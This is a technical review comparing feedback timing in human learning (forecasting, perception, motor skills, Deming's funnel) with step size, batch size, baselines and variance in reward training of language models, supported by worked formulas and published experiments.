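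Over-correction is another possible explanation for the scatter. A forecaster whose estimate was a point too high for one country may go a point lower for the next, even though much of the first error was due to chance. But in the first experiment, the feedback group's forecasts still scattered more in the second session, when the group had no new errors to correct. Over-correction could have contributed to the scatter in the first session but cannot easily explain why it lasted.

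It is also possible that people did not become less consistent. Nobody forecast the same country twice, so variable error reflects both people's inconsistency and how much the countries differed in predictability. Niu and Harvey calculated the errors of two fixed rules, which have no judgment noise. One forecasts the average of the previous ten years, and the other extends a straight line through those years.

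| | Constant error | Variable error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Straight-line trend | −0.17 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Someone who followed the averaging rule perfectly would therefore have a variable error of 0.65, almost as high as the real no-feedback group's 0.68. Switching to the trend rule would reduce their overestimate and increase their variable error, but it would not make them less consistent.

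Suppose that 21% of the no-feedback group used the trend rule and the rest used the average, and that feedback raised the share of trend users to 44%. Constant error would fall from 0.38 to 0.22, as in the experiment, and variable error would rise from 0.70 to 0.76. A change of rule could therefore produce more than half of the increase in variable error that Niu and Harvey observed. It would not explain all of their results, because the absolute errors of these hypothetical groups would be 0.78 and 0.82, while both real groups had 0.88. Each participant's forecasts are public, so researchers could test how closely people followed either rule.

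Falling inflation may also partly explain the reduction in bias. Inflation fell between 2018 and 2019 in 14 of the 20 countries, and people who saw outcomes could have noticed. Niu and Harvey doubt this explanation because forecasts did not decline steadily during the first session. But they also argue that people learn what they need from one or two outcomes, in which case forecasts would not decline steadily anyway.

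### Feedback on perceptual judgments

*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two perception experiments with 518 adults in total, about half of whom received feedback after every trial. Feedback reduced *response bias*, a leaning towards one of the possible answers. It did not affect *sensitivity*, the ability to tell the stimuli apart, even after seven days of training.

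In the standard theory of such tasks, each look at a stimulus produces an internal reading that varies randomly. A person judging whether a pattern tilts left or right, for example, answers "right" if the reading is above some cutoff. A badly placed cutoff causes response bias. Sensitivity is the distance between the average readings for the two stimuli, divided by the standard deviation of the readings.

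A person who moved their cutoff after every piece of feedback would add a second source of scatter. If the cutoff varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation would be √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, and measured sensitivity would drop to 1.79. The perceptual experiments detected no such drop, which counts against the idea that trial-by-trial feedback always makes people less consistent. There could still have been a small drop, or one offset by better perception.

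Niu and Harvey found a similar split in people's confidence. Participants rated the chance that each forecast would be within 20% of the actual figure, and most were overconfident. Feedback made them less overconfident on average but no better at telling which countries were hard to forecast. In both cases people seem to have learned a general correction, and one or two outcomes may be enough to suggest one. Such a correction may not remove a bias completely. In *Feedback reduces but does not eliminate confirmation bias*, Maechler, Donner and Stocker (2024) found that feedback only weakened people's tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with an answer they have already chosen.

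False feedback can lower accuracy even when it is given after a group of judgments. In *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge small offsets between two lines. When the feedback was often the reverse of the truth, accuracy fell, and it recovered once the feedback stopped. Accuracy also fell in a second experiment, where people estimated their own score after every eight judgments and then received feedback that contradicted the estimate. An earlier experiment by Aberg and Herzog had found no effect of feedback in blocks of seven. Yang and colleagues suggest that those participants had not assessed their own performance, so they held no belief that the feedback could contradict.

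### Practising movements with less feedback

Psychologists have studied the timing of feedback most thoroughly in movement. In a typical experiment, people practise a movement, such as reaching a target in a set time, and find out after some or all attempts how far off they were. Later they take a *retention test*, in which they perform the movement without feedback. The test is needed because feedback can help someone correct the next attempt without teaching them anything lasting.

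According to the *guidance hypothesis*, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in 1984, feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but harms later performance. One suggested reason is that learners rely on the feedback and don't learn to sense their own errors. Another suggested reason is that they over-correct random errors. A dart player whose aim is good may miss to the right by chance. If they respond by aiming further left, their throws will vary more than if they had kept the same aim.

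Three early experiments supported the hypothesis, and Niu and Harvey used them in designing their own. Schmidt, Young, Swinnen and Shapiro (1989) gave people feedback after every attempt or in summaries of 5, 10 or 15 attempts. People who got feedback less often made larger errors during practice but smaller ones on the retention test. Wulf and Schmidt (1989) compared feedback on every attempt with feedback on two thirds of them. The groups did about equally well during practice, but the group with less feedback did better later. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) found similar results with feedback on half or a third of attempts.

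Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *Common Principles in Three Paradigms Suggest New Concepts for Training*, concluded from such results that the methods that produce the fastest improvement in training can be worse in the long term. According to Niu and Harvey, Schmidt and Bjork thought that scarcer feedback makes practice harder, so people put in more effort, which helps them later. This explanation does not depend on over-correction.

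Later results were mixed. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, found that frequent feedback helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) pooled 40 studies and found that the reversal between practice and retention depended on particular laboratory tasks and extensive practice, rather than occurring generally. They concluded only that teachers need not give feedback after every attempt, since giving less did no harm.

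The largest review, *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* (McKay and colleagues, 2022), also gives the hypothesis little support. It combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reduced feedback at any time of testing. McKay and colleagues judged the individual studies far too small to be informative.

*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* found 74 eligible articles but could calculate effects for only 37 studies, with 1,145 participants. Reduced feedback was better by 0.06 standard deviations in retention tests soon after practice and by 0.21 in delayed ones, but the difference between these figures was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). If the true benefit is 0.21, an experiment needs about 356 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of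 detecting it. The studies averaged only 31 people each, so individually they are weak evidence for or against the guidance hypothesis.

Most of these experiments measure how accurate people are, not how consistent. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* (2016) measured both. Participants learned a new way of coordinating the joints of an arm, and on either all or half of their attempts they heard sounds that indicated how well they were doing. Variable error did not differ between the groups during practice or afterwards, and the group that got feedback on every attempt retained the movement better. The researchers had expected that group to move more variably and retain less. Participants heard the feedback while they moved, so they could have used it differently from a score that comes afterwards.

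### Results since 2022

Newer experiments have been inconclusive. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (2024) gave four groups feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of their attempts at a balancing task. Only the 67% group improved, both right after practice and on a later retention test, and the paper presents this as support for the guidance hypothesis. But the 33% group did not improve, so the result doesn't show that less feedback is better in general. The differences between the groups could also be due to chance, even though only one group improved significantly.

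*The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* (Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe, 2026) comes closer to the conditions of reward training, because some participants received only a score. Each of 120 people made 600 quick eye movements to a bar on a screen. They gained points for landing on one half of the bar and lost points for landing on the other. Both amounts grew towards the middle, where the loss was twice the gain. The best place to aim therefore depended on how variable a person's eye movements were.

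Half the participants learned how many points they had scored, and the other half saw where their eyes had landed. Within each half, one group of 20 received feedback on each movement right after making it. A second group received a summary of the last 30 movements after every 30, and a third received that summary after every movement. The first and third groups received feedback equally often, so comparing them isolates the effect of pooling feedback across movements.

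People who saw their score after each movement did best. They beat the group with a constantly updated summary by about 1.3 standard deviations and the group with a summary every 30 movements by about 0.8. Their average landing points also varied least from person to person. In machine-learning terms, this resembles low run-to-run variance more than low sampling variance, because it compares different learners after the same training. Feedback on each movement therefore brought people closer to the best aim and made them more alike, with no trade-off between the two.

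Wolf and colleagues also looked for signs of over-correction. After landing in the penalty area, someone who over-corrects should next land further than usual on the safe side. With feedback on each movement, people's next landing point was indistinguishable from their own average. With summaries, they stayed nearer the penalty area for several movements and gradually returned to their average. They did so even between summaries, when they saw no feedback, so their aim seems to drift on its own. Wolf and colleagues point out that the faster return with feedback on each movement need not be a deliberate correction, because an unusually bad movement is likely to be followed by a more typical one anyway.

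In the second half of the experiment, the researchers added random error to the feedback. Participants who saw each score still did much better than those who saw the constantly updated summary, but their lead over those who saw a summary every 30 movements shrank to 0.5 standard deviations and was no longer statistically reliable. The smaller lead is consistent with pooling helping most when feedback is noisy, but groups of 20 are too small to establish this. The summaries listed averages, ranges and quartiles, which may have been hard to use. The experiment had no retention test, so it did not test whether the advantage of immediate scores would last.

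### What could carry over to a learning algorithm

Over-correction is the finding that applies most directly to model training, because an algorithm with a large step size can also over-correct after one noisy score. However, people do not always over-correct. They can discount a surprising outcome, and participants in the eye-movement experiment showed no sign of over-correcting even though they saw every score.

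People's tendency to imitate noise is much less likely to carry over to trained models. If the reward depends on how close a forecast is to the outcome, scattering forecasts around the best estimate lowers the average reward, so training should discourage it. People's effort and reliance on feedback are also poor guides to how models behave, because an algorithm does not try harder when scores are scarce. In people, frequent feedback also seems to reduce the scatter caused by drifting aim. A model lacks this source of scatter because its parameters stay fixed between updates.

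People can also learn from feedback much faster than models. After one or two outcomes, a forecaster can conclude that their estimates tend to be too high and lower all the later ones. Reward training usually makes many small changes, so a model that receives ten scores may well learn more than one that receives two. Niu and Harvey's finding that extra feedback did not reduce bias further is therefore weak evidence about how many updates a model needs.

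The scatter that persisted after feedback stopped would also need a different explanation in a model. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so any chance error from the last few updates becomes fixed and counts as variance between training runs.

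## What the mathematics predicts for a learner updated after every example

The simplest learner that can over-correct holds a single number. Let t be the right answer and θ the learner's current answer. Each example supplies a noisy reading of the error, t + ε − θ, where the noise ε averages zero and has variance s². The learner then corrects a fraction k of that reading:

new θ = θ + k × (t + ε − θ)

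The fraction k is the step size. With k = 1 the learner moves all the way to where the latest example points, and with k = 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way.

The noise averages out of the bias, so each update multiplies the bias by (1 − k), and after n updates the share left is (1 − k)ⁿ. For the variance, it helps to write the update as

new θ = (1 − k) × θ + k × (t + ε)

The noise in a new example is independent of everything the learner has already absorbed, so the variances of the two parts add:

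new variance = (1 − k)² × old variance + k² × s²

The variance stops changing when the new value equals the old one. Solving for that value gives

settled variance = k × s² / (2 − k)

A larger k removes bias faster but leaves more variance, which is the suspected trade-off. With k = 0.1, the variance settles at s²/19, so even after thousands of examples the learner is only as precise as a plain average of 19. The influence of old examples fades at the same rate as the starting bias.

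This is run-to-run variance, the spread among learners that received different noise. Versions of one learner saved far apart in training would have the same spread, so it is also checkpoint variance. Sampling variance is zero, because the learner gives the same answer every time until the next update.

If the learner averages B readings before each update, the only change to the formula is that the noise variance falls from s² to s²/B. The learner then settles at a variance of k × s² / ((2 − k) × B).

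### Deming's funnel

The case k = 1 is a famous classroom demonstration. According to Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming used it to teach managers not to react to chance, and credited it to Lloyd Nelson. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target, and each marble rolls a little way in a random direction. Deming's first rule is to leave the funnel alone, and his second is to measure each miss and move the funnel the same distance the other way. Pyzdek quotes the rules in *Tampering effects and diagnosis* and reports that correcting every miss doubles the variance of where the marbles land.

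The variance doubles because a full correction removes any error in the aim but replaces it with the last marble's random roll, reversed. The next marble lands at its own roll minus the previous one, and the difference between two independent rolls has variance 2s². Half of that comes from the aim, matching the formula for k = 1, and half from the new marble's roll. For other values of k, the landing points have variance 2s²/(2 − k), so correcting a tenth of each miss raises the variance by only 5%.

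Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* reprints 15 funnel drops from one of Deming's books. The average squared miss is 7.6 when the funnel is left alone and 20.7 when each miss is fully corrected, using the same random rolls. The increase is more than twofold because the rolls in this short series happened to alternate in sign. Correcting a tenth of each miss would have given about 8.

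Shraim (2018) describes a physical version in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, in which student volunteers launched balls from a catapult. When the students could adjust the catapult to hit a target, the estimated spread grew from 11.1 to 28.1 inches. This somewhat overstates the harm, because Shraim calculated the spread from the differences between successive launches, and over-correction makes successive launches zig-zag. Following Deming's second rule exactly would multiply such an estimate by 1.7, but the true standard deviation by only 1.4. The students' estimate grew by a factor of 2.5, so their adjustments probably added scatter in other ways as well.

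The demonstration somewhat favors leaving the funnel alone, because the funnel starts on target and there is no bias to remove. If it started off target by more than one standard deviation of the marbles' roll, full correction would give a lower squared error in the long run than leaving it alone. Whether correction helps also depends on whether the target drifts. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the situations in which adjustment does harm are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades.

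Suppose the right answer moves by a random amount between examples, with a standard deviation one tenth that of the noise. A learner with k = 0.1 then settles at an average squared error of 0.105 s², which is almost the best any constant step can do. With k = 0.01 the learner lags behind the target and its error is 0.51 s², and with k = 1 its error is 1.01 s². Frequent small corrections work best here, and a learner that stopped correcting would get steadily worse.

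### The same 100 examples, singly and in batches

We can compare per-example with batched feedback by giving each learner 100 examples about a fixed target and varying only the batch size and step size.

| Schedule | Updates | Starting bias left | Variance after 100 examples | Settled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, k = 0.1 | 100 | 0.003% | 0.053 s² | 0.053 s² |
| Batches of 10, k = 0.1 | 10 | 35% | 0.0046 s² | 0.0053 s² |
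| Batches of 10, k = 0.65 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.048 s² | 0.048 s² |
| One at a time, k = 0.0105 | 100 | 35% | 0.0046 s² | 0.0053 s² |

When both learners use a step size of k = 0.1, updating after every example removes nearly all the bias but leaves about ten times the variance of batched updating. Raising the batched learner's step size to 0.65 gives it the same low bias and almost as much variance as the per-example learner. Lowering the per-example learner's step size to 0.0105 makes it practically identical to the batched learner at k = 0.1. The step size can therefore produce this tradeoff under either schedule, and an experimenter who compared the schedules only at k = 0.1 would wrongly attribute it to per-example feedback.

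The outcome depends mainly on how far the learner moves per example, which is roughly k divided by B. At equal bias, batching still gives about 9% less variance in this case, because it weights the examples within a batch equally instead of favouring the latest.

Two other schedules do better than either of the low-bias ones. A learner that pools all 100 examples into one batch and takes a full step ends with no bias and a variance of 0.01 s². So does a learner that updates after every example with a step of 1 for the first example, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Both learners compute the plain average of the 100 readings. In this model, updating after every example therefore does as well as pooling if the step size falls at the right rate. The extra variance comes from keeping a large step to the end, though a shrinking step would be a poor choice for a target that keeps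 moving.

Which schedule has the lower error depends on the starting bias. With k = 0.1, the per-example schedule has the lower squared error after 100 examples if the learner started more than about 0.63 s from the right answer, and the batched schedule does if it started closer. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) describes a related theoretical result for linear regression, in which a batch size of one is the most efficient early in training, while bias dominates the error, and larger batches become efficient once variance dominates.

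Experiments on people cannot hold k fixed. Someone who hears about one result in five may well react more strongly to it than someone who hears about all of them, so the two could end up equally erratic. This may partly explain why experiments on feedback frequency have given such mixed results.

### From one number to a neural network

Language models have billions of parameters, and their training minimises something more complicated than a squared distance. The standard method is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates from a few examples the direction that would reduce the error and moves the parameters that way. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analysed SGD with a constant step size. They found that the parameters first travel towards a good solution and then bounce around it indefinitely. The variance of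 the bouncing is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the batch size. For a single parameter it is

settled variance = step size × noise variance / (2 × curvature × batch size)

where the curvature measures how sharply the error rises on either side of the solution. With a curvature of 1 this is k × s² / (2B), which matches the formula for the one-number learner when k is small.

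The result assumes that the gradient noise is normally distributed with about constant variance, that the steps are small, and that the error is bowl-shaped near the solution. Mandt and colleagues warn that these assumptions often fail early in training, when the parameters are still far from any solution. Reward training of a language model may never reach the settled stage, because developers usually stop while the model is still improving.

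The shape of the bowl also affects bias. The bouncing parameters are right on average if the bowl rises equally steeply on both sides, but if one side is steeper, they spend more time on the gentler side, which shifts their average that way. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that this error is zero for quadratic bowls but generally proportional to the step size. A large constant step can therefore add both bias and variance instead of trading one for the other.

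The table suggests that when the batch grows tenfold, the step size should grow about tenfold too. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) traces this linear rule for SGD to an informal argument from 2017, which later work justified mathematically. But developers rarely train language models with plain SGD. As *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) points out, they use an algorithm called Adam, for which a different rule makes more sense.

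Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size. When noise dominates, averaging b examples shrinks that typical size by a factor of √b, so Adam magnifies the useful part of the gradient by √b. The principle from the table still applies, but keeping the movement per example constant now requires a step size proportional to √b instead of b.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the square-root rule in reward training, using GRPO on mathematics problems. With the rule, the models improved at nearly the same rate per answer for batches of 512 to 8,192 answers per update. When the researchers doubled the batch without changing the step size, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score. The two largest batches, of 16,384 and 32,768 answers, did not fit this pattern even with the rule.

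The one-number model also breaks down when batches are too large. Scaling k = 0.1 in proportion to a batch of 30 gives k = 3, so each update overshoots the target by twice the original error. Any k above 2 makes the error grow without limit. A longer step can therefore make up for fewer updates only up to a point, and a growing batch reaches that point sooner when the step size per example is larger.

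Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, found a limit of this kind when the training procedure made eight updates from each collection of answers. At their highest step size, a model that collected 4,096 answers at a time needed 2.3 times as many answers to reach 15% accuracy as one that collected 512. They explain that fewer, longer steps lose more progress to curvature. The timing of training failures, by contrast, followed the amount of data. Without a standard safeguard that limits how much each word's probability can change, the small-batch model broke down after 648 updates and the large-batch model after 56 to 80, but both had used between 30,000 and 50,000 answers. A breakdown is a cruder fault than inconsistency, but this result is evidence against the idea that the number of updates causes the harm.

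The square-root rule is not exact either. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that in ordinary training on text, the best step size rose only about threefold as the batch grew from 1 to 1,024, whereas the rule predicts a 32-fold increase. An experiment that relied on the rule to compare single-example updates and large batches fairly could easily use a poor step size for one of them.

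### A reward that is wrong by a constant

So far the feedback has been right on average. Suppose instead that every reading contains the same error c, so that the learner receives t + c + ε − θ. In the update formula, t + c replaces t, so the learner settles at t + c, with a bias of c, whatever the step size or batch size. Averaging a thousand readings reduces the noise but leaves the bias at c.

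The step size still determines how quickly the learner picks up the error in the feedback. Suppose the right answer is 10, the learner starts at 9, and the feedback pulls it towards 13. After 100 single updates, the average answer is 13.0 with k = 0.1 and 11.6 with k = 0.0105. The bias has grown from 1 to 3 in the quick learner and to 1.6 in the slow one, and the quick learner also has more variance.

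The forecasters in Niu and Harvey's experiments saw true inflation figures, so they never faced this problem. It is routine in reward training because reward models are themselves systematically biased. The prediction that per-example feedback lowers bias therefore holds only if the model starts further from the right answer than the reward's target is. Otherwise, we can predict only that the model will move closer to that target.

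### Two equally good answers

The one-number learner receives a measure of its error whatever its current answer is. A language model in reward training, however, receives feedback only on the answers it produces, and each update changes which answers it will produce next.

Consider a model that can answer a question with A or B, both equally good. It answers A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

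where z is a single adjustable parameter. At z = 0 the two answers are equally likely. Both earn a reward of 1, and the training procedure subtracts no baseline. Applied to one sampled answer, the basic reward update is then

- z rises by α × (1 − p) if the model answered A;
- z falls by α × p if the model answered B.

On average z does not change, because it rises by α × (1 − p) with probability p and falls by α × p with probability 1 − p, and the two cancel. But each update moves z toward the answer that just appeared, which makes that answer more likely next time. With α = 1, three A's in a row raise p from 0.50 to 0.76. The chance that the first three answers are all the same is 44%, compared with 25% for a fair coin.

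This resembles Deming's fourth rule, under which the operator sets the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed. Olsen notes that the aim then follows a random walk away from the target, because each adjustment takes the previous result as its reference. The model's walk slows near p = 0 and p = 1, where one answer hardly ever appears. After enough updates, most runs are stuck near 0 or 1.

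If A is scored as 1 and B as 0, a model that answers A with probability p has a sampling variance of p × (1 − p). The run-to-run variance is the variance of p across runs. The average sampling variance and the run-to-run variance always add up to 0.25, because by symmetry half of all answers across runs are A. At the start, all of it is sampling variance. After one update with α = 1, sampling variance is 0.235 and run-to-run variance is 0.015. Once each run has settled on one answer, nearly all of the variance is run-to-run.

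The step size per example also determines how widely p varies in this process. With α = 0.1, a hundred single updates typically leave p between 0.38 and 0.62. At the same α, ten updates that each average ten answers leave it between 0.49 and 0.51. Raising α to 1 for the batched model restores the wider range.

Lock-in need not be permanent under this update. If the model keeps answering A, z rises by less each time, and the probability of B falls only in proportion to 1/n after n repeats. With α = 0.1, B still has about one chance in a thousand after 10,000 repeats, so it will eventually appear and pull z back down. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses the term *committal rate* for how fast the other answers lose probability when an algorithm keeps sampling the same one.

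The rate is much higher for *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled answer. Its steps do not shrink as the model becomes more certain, so the probabilities of the other answers shrink exponentially. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved that this variant can settle permanently on the worse of two answers if the baseline is below the rewards of both. They ran it 100 times at each of three step sizes, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. As the step size increased, the share of runs that ended on the worse answer rose from 5% to 14% to 22%. In this experiment, larger steps made the outcome less consistent between runs and lowered the average reward.

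### What a baseline changes

When the two rewards are equal, a baseline equal to the average reward keeps z from moving, because r − b is zero for both answers. Most reward training uses some baseline of this kind. Per-example feedback makes it harder to get, because there are no other answers to average over. GRPO cannot learn from one answer at a time, since the answer's score would always equal the average of its group. A per-example system has to take its baseline from past scores or from a separate model that predicts them.

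Chung and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can affect which answer a model learns, as well as how noisy its gradients are. On a task with three possible answers worth 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared a baseline half a point above the noise-minimising value with one half a point below it. The two produce equally noisy gradients. With the low baseline, some of the 15 runs of natural policy gradient settled on the second-best answer, while with the high baseline all of them found the best. The noise-minimising baseline also sometimes failed. A low baseline makes most rewards count as good, so the model repeats whatever it just did, while a high one discourages repetition, so the model keeps trying other answers. Gradient noise is therefore a poor measure of inconsistency, because less of it can accompany more variance between runs.

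A baseline also no longer preserves the balance between good answers when the model can give a bad one. Suppose the model can give two good answers, G1 and G2, or a bad one, and a group of two contains G1 and the bad answer. G1 scores above the group's average and the bad answer below it. The update therefore raises the parameter for G1, lowers the parameter for the bad answer by the same amount, and leaves the parameter for G2 unchanged. G1 has become more likely relative to G2 only because it was sampled. It will now be sampled more often, so it will receive more of the later increases.

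Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. When there are several equally good answers and one bad one, both the basic update and GRPO drive the model towards a single good answer. Many developers add a penalty for departing from the starting model, which prevents this collapse under the basic update. The good answers then keep their original proportions, but the model's answers never become more varied than they were at the start.

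*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates the collapse in a small simulation with three correct answers, running GRPO for 300 updates with five random seeds. The models stayed accurate but concentrated on fewer of the correct answers. Once an answer had become too rare to appear in the samples, it received almost no updates and did not recover. The collapse was faster and more predictable when the starting probabilities were more uneven. It therefore counts as run-to-run variance when the starting probabilities are even, because the seed determines which answer dominates, and as systematic bias when they are uneven, because most runs should then favour the same answer.

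Pooling several answers can even create such a lean if the reward is agreement. Some training methods have no access to right answers and reward the model for matching the majority of its own samples. With one sample, the answer is always its own majority and earns 1, so the result is the directionless walk described above. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups. For groups of three and no baseline, the average change in z works out as

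α × p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the model moves steadily towards whichever answer it already favours. If that answer is wrong, the extra samples turn a random error into a systematic one.

### Scores for each step of an answer

Scoring the steps within an answer raises a separate question about the bias and variance of each update. Whether training should make a step more likely depends on the step's *advantage*, which is how much better things went after it than expected beforehand. One way to estimate the advantage is to add up the scores from that step to the end and subtract the expected total. This estimate gives the right update on average, but it includes random variation from every later step.

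The alternative is to train a second model, the *value function*, to predict the total score still to come from any point. The estimate for one step is then

score for the step + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

This estimate includes the randomness of only one step, so it is much less noisy. But if the value function's predictions are wrong, the update is wrong in the same way every time. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced a setting, λ, that mixes the two approaches. With λ = 1 the estimate uses all the later scores, and with λ = 0 it relies on the value function after a single step. Values in between give later steps progressively less weight.

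Suppose that ten steps remain, that each score carries independent noise with variance 1, and that the value function is off by 0.5 at the next step. The full sum from one answer has an expected squared error of 10, while the one-step estimate has 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. Averaging over 100 answers reduces the full sum's error to 0.10 but the one-step estimate's only to 0.26, because the 0.25 that comes from bias remains. The two errors are equal at 36 answers. A system that updates after every answer therefore has more reason to rely on a value function than one that pools hundreds of answers. If it does rely on one, its updates will be more biased, which is the opposite of what the experiments on forecasters would suggest.

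These are errors in the updates, and they affect the model's answers only through training. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that, on control tasks, estimates with more bias and less noise gave faster progress at first, but less biased estimates led to better performance in the end.

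## Training experiments that vary how often and on how much data a model is updated

The one-number learner remains stable when it updates after every example, as long as its step size is small. Experiments on neural networks broadly agree, though other settings also matter. Most of these experiments report only an average score, so they are better evidence on whether frequent updates harm learning than on whether those updates trade bias for inconsistency.

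### Updating on one example at a time

The best evidence that single-example updates destabilise training comes from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards to play video games or control simulated robots. These networks usually learn from batches of stored experience. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) removed the storage, so standard algorithms had to learn from each step as it happened and then discard it. Even with tuned settings, the algorithms failed to learn stably across the benchmarks, a problem the paper calls the *stream barrier*.

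The same paper also presents a way to overcome the barrier. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its redesigned algorithms learn reliably from single steps, with one shared group of settings. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), the researchers found that large step sizes were a key source of the instability and wrote an update rule that limits overshooting. Games and robots are also harder than language models in one respect, because successive moments of a game resemble each other and several updates in a row can push the network in the same wrong direction, whereas a language model's developers can shuffle its questions.

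The best evidence for the opposite case comes from language models trained to predict ordinary text. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* compared seven batch sizes, from 1 to 4,096 examples, on a model with 30 million parameters. The researchers tuned the step size and other settings separately for each batch size. With all four update algorithms they tried, the model predicted new text best when trained at the smallest batch size. Training on one example at a time also worked across a wider range of step sizes than training on large batches.

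The researchers then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Adam, updating on one example at a time, beat a standard recipe with batches of 512, but they lacked the resources to tune the standard recipe's step size. On a model a tenth as large, where they did tune it, the two methods performed equally well.

One setting in the Adam optimizer explains why earlier studies found small batches unstable. Adam estimates the typical size of a gradient from a running average of squared gradients, and developers often have it discard about 5% of the old average at every update. Half of the average then comes from the last 7,000 or so examples when batches contain 512, but from only the last 14 when the model is updated on single examples, which makes the average erratic. The researchers instead had the average cover the same amount of text at every batch size, which for single examples means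 discarding about 0.01% per update. When they repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than larger ones, this change alone removed the disadvantage. An experimenter who retuned only the step size could therefore attribute instability to single-example updates when Adam's averaging setting caused it.

These results may not extend to reward training, because a single example of text provides far more feedback than a single reward. In the 30-million-parameter experiments, each example was 512 tokens long, and the model received a correction for its prediction of each token. A "batch of one" therefore pooled hundreds of corrections, whereas a reward for a whole answer is one number. The paper also measures average prediction error, not how much repeated runs differ.

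The two lines of research are compatible, because single-example updates tend to fail with settings that developers chose for batches but can work with settings chosen for single examples. Neither line of research tested a language model that learns from one scored answer at a time.

### Batch size in reward training

With a rescaled step size, Li and colleagues' models learned about equally well from batches of 512 to 8,192 answers. The researchers also recorded the size of the gradients, which noise inflates. As the batch grew 16-fold, the typical gradient shrank by a factor of about 3.7, close to the 4 that pure noise would produce. The small-batch models therefore learned about as well from much noisier updates.

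A second set of runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that relies on a value function and can learn from one answer per question. The learning curves again nearly matched, for batches of 256 to 2,048 answers. But Li and colleagues define a match by average performance, and point out that equally good models can differ in what they have learned. Their results therefore don't show whether the small-batch models were less consistent.

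In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that large batches had an advantage in long training runs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tracked the share of 1,000 held-out problems it answered correctly. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run to estimate the share the model would approach with unlimited computing power.

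| Batch size | Estimated ceiling | Computing time to reach half the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 GPU-hours |
| 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 GPU-hours |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 GPU-hours |

Three repeat runs at a batch size of 768 gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. By that standard, the two smaller batch sizes had equivalent ceilings and the largest had a higher one. Small batches looked better early in training but fell behind later.

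The one-number model predicts this pattern when every batch size uses the same step size. Khatri and colleagues report a constant step size and mention no adjustment for batch size, so a smaller step might have raised the ceiling of the small-batch runs. The run with the largest batch also lasted longer, at 100,000 GPU-hours compared with 16,000 for the standard runs. Finally, a ceiling on accuracy could reflect either bias or inconsistency, because a model that gets the same third of the problems wrong every time has the same accuracy as one that gets every problem wrong a third of the time.

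### One answer per question

GRPO compares several answers to the same question. Some newer methods use only one answer per question, but each update still pools answers to many questions, so the feedback is not per-example.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 128 answers per update, using either one answer to each of 128 problems or four answers to each of 32. Both versions used the same step size, as they should when the batch size is the same. Over 30 evaluations on competition mathematics, the version with one answer per problem led by an average of 0.43 percentage points, but over the last seven, the version with four led by 0.22. Li and colleagues and Khatri and colleagues likewise found that the number of answers per question made little difference when the total per update stayed the same.

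A missing baseline matters much more. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 512 answers per update and measured its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Answers per question | Baseline | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Average for the same question | 300 | 0.471 |
| 1 | None | 300 | 0.192 |
| 1 | Average of the whole batch | 300 | 0.431 |
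| 1 | Weighted average of the batch, adjusted for each question | 150 | 0.473 |

Without a baseline, the model got worse as training went on. Its average score on five further benchmarks, mostly of skills other than mathematics, fell from 68.2 before reward training to 60.9 at the end. All four versions used the same number of answers per update, so batch size cannot explain the decline. The algorithm also matters. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, training without a baseline reached 0.458, compared with 0.502 with eight answers per question. The comparison is complicated by how often the training questions were repeated. In 300 updates, the versions with one answer per question went through them almost nine times, while the version with eight answers went through them about once.

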